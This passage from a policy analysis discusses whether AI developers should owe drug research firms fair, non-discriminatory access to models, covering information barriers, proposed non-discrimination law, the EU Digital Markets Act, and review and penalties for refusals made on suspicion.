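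A developer could formally maintain the barrier while its employees still shared information over lunch or moved from one team to the other. An outside auditor could catch some of this by inspecting records of who opened which files. A waiting period before safety reviewers join the drug team would also help. Research partners would still need contracts that limit how the developer uses their data.

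### Non-discrimination rules

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law that would forbid developers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, quality or access to new versions. It would apply even when the developer owned, partnered with or had invested in one of the customers. Developers could still sell different tiers at different prices, but they would have to publish their policies on refusing service. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) compare the idea to the rules that made railways and telephone companies serve customers without discrimination.

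Under this rule, a developer could probably still refuse a laboratory that had failed a fair security check, because that laboratory would not be in the same situation as one that had passed. But the developer would have trouble justifying a five-month head start for a partner over a competitor that had passed the same check. The rule therefore works well with an independent credential, which would establish which customers are alike. Without one, a developer could always find some difference between its partner's security and a competitor's.

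The proposal's sample wording would need revision to apply to drug research. It bars a developer from using confidential information "derived from a third-party app" to compete with that app. This would protect a company that sells software built on Claude, but may not cover a laboratory that types an unpublished protein sequence directly into Claude.

The safety wording is also weak. It lets developers refuse anyone on certain government lists of security risks, but a suspicious laboratory may not be on any list. Another clause covers malicious activity, but read literally, it means only that the law does not require developers to guard against it. The drafters presumably meant that the law would not stop developers from guarding against it.

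Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass such a law, because they expect companies to challenge an FTC rule in court and think suing developers one at a time would be slow. Their text is a model for legislators, not a bill. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that did not become law, would have banned large digital platforms from favouring their own products. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but it would have applied only to platforms that the FTC and the Department of Justice had designated.

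The EU already has a similar law, the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own services or giving other businesses access on discriminatory terms. Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May that the European Commission had recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. A European biotechnology firm complaining about access would therefore have to rely mainly on the general rules against abuse of dominance.

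### Refusing on suspicion

The most serious objection to any duty to supply is that a developer may have good reason to distrust an applicant but be unable to prove anything. Anthropic banned the scientists who had hidden their identities and locations even though it could not tell whether their research was legitimate. If those scientists had held valid credentials and a right to sue, Anthropic might have had to restore their access or defend its suspicion in court, and a cautious legal department might have chosen to restore access.

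The CREATES Act avoids this choice by taking the safety decision away from the seller, and it also protects the seller from liability. Similar protection would make AI developers more willing to give small firms access, but less likely to monitor what those firms did, because they would have less reason to.

A duty to supply also invites excessive demands. A generic drug company decides for itself how many samples are "sufficient", and an article in LSIPR, a journal on life-sciences patents, objects that it could keep asking for more. With a similar right to model access, an AI company could set up a small biotechnology firm and use it to collect millions of answers for training a rival model. Any duty to supply a model would therefore need a limit on usage.

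A narrower duty could let developers act on suspicion while discouraging them from inventing it. A developer could suspend a customer immediately, but would have to show its evidence to an independent reviewer within a few days. If the reviewer found the suspicion reasonable, the suspension would stand, even if the customer later turned out to be harmless. If the reviewer found that the developer had used safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor, the developer would pay a penalty.

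The penalty would have to be large because delay can be profitable. In the earlier example of ten small drug firms, a three-month delay cost the developer $500,000 in revenue and could earn it up to $5 million. A penalty of $4.5 million would cancel that profit if reviewers caught every case. If they caught only one in three, the penalty would have to be $13.5 million.
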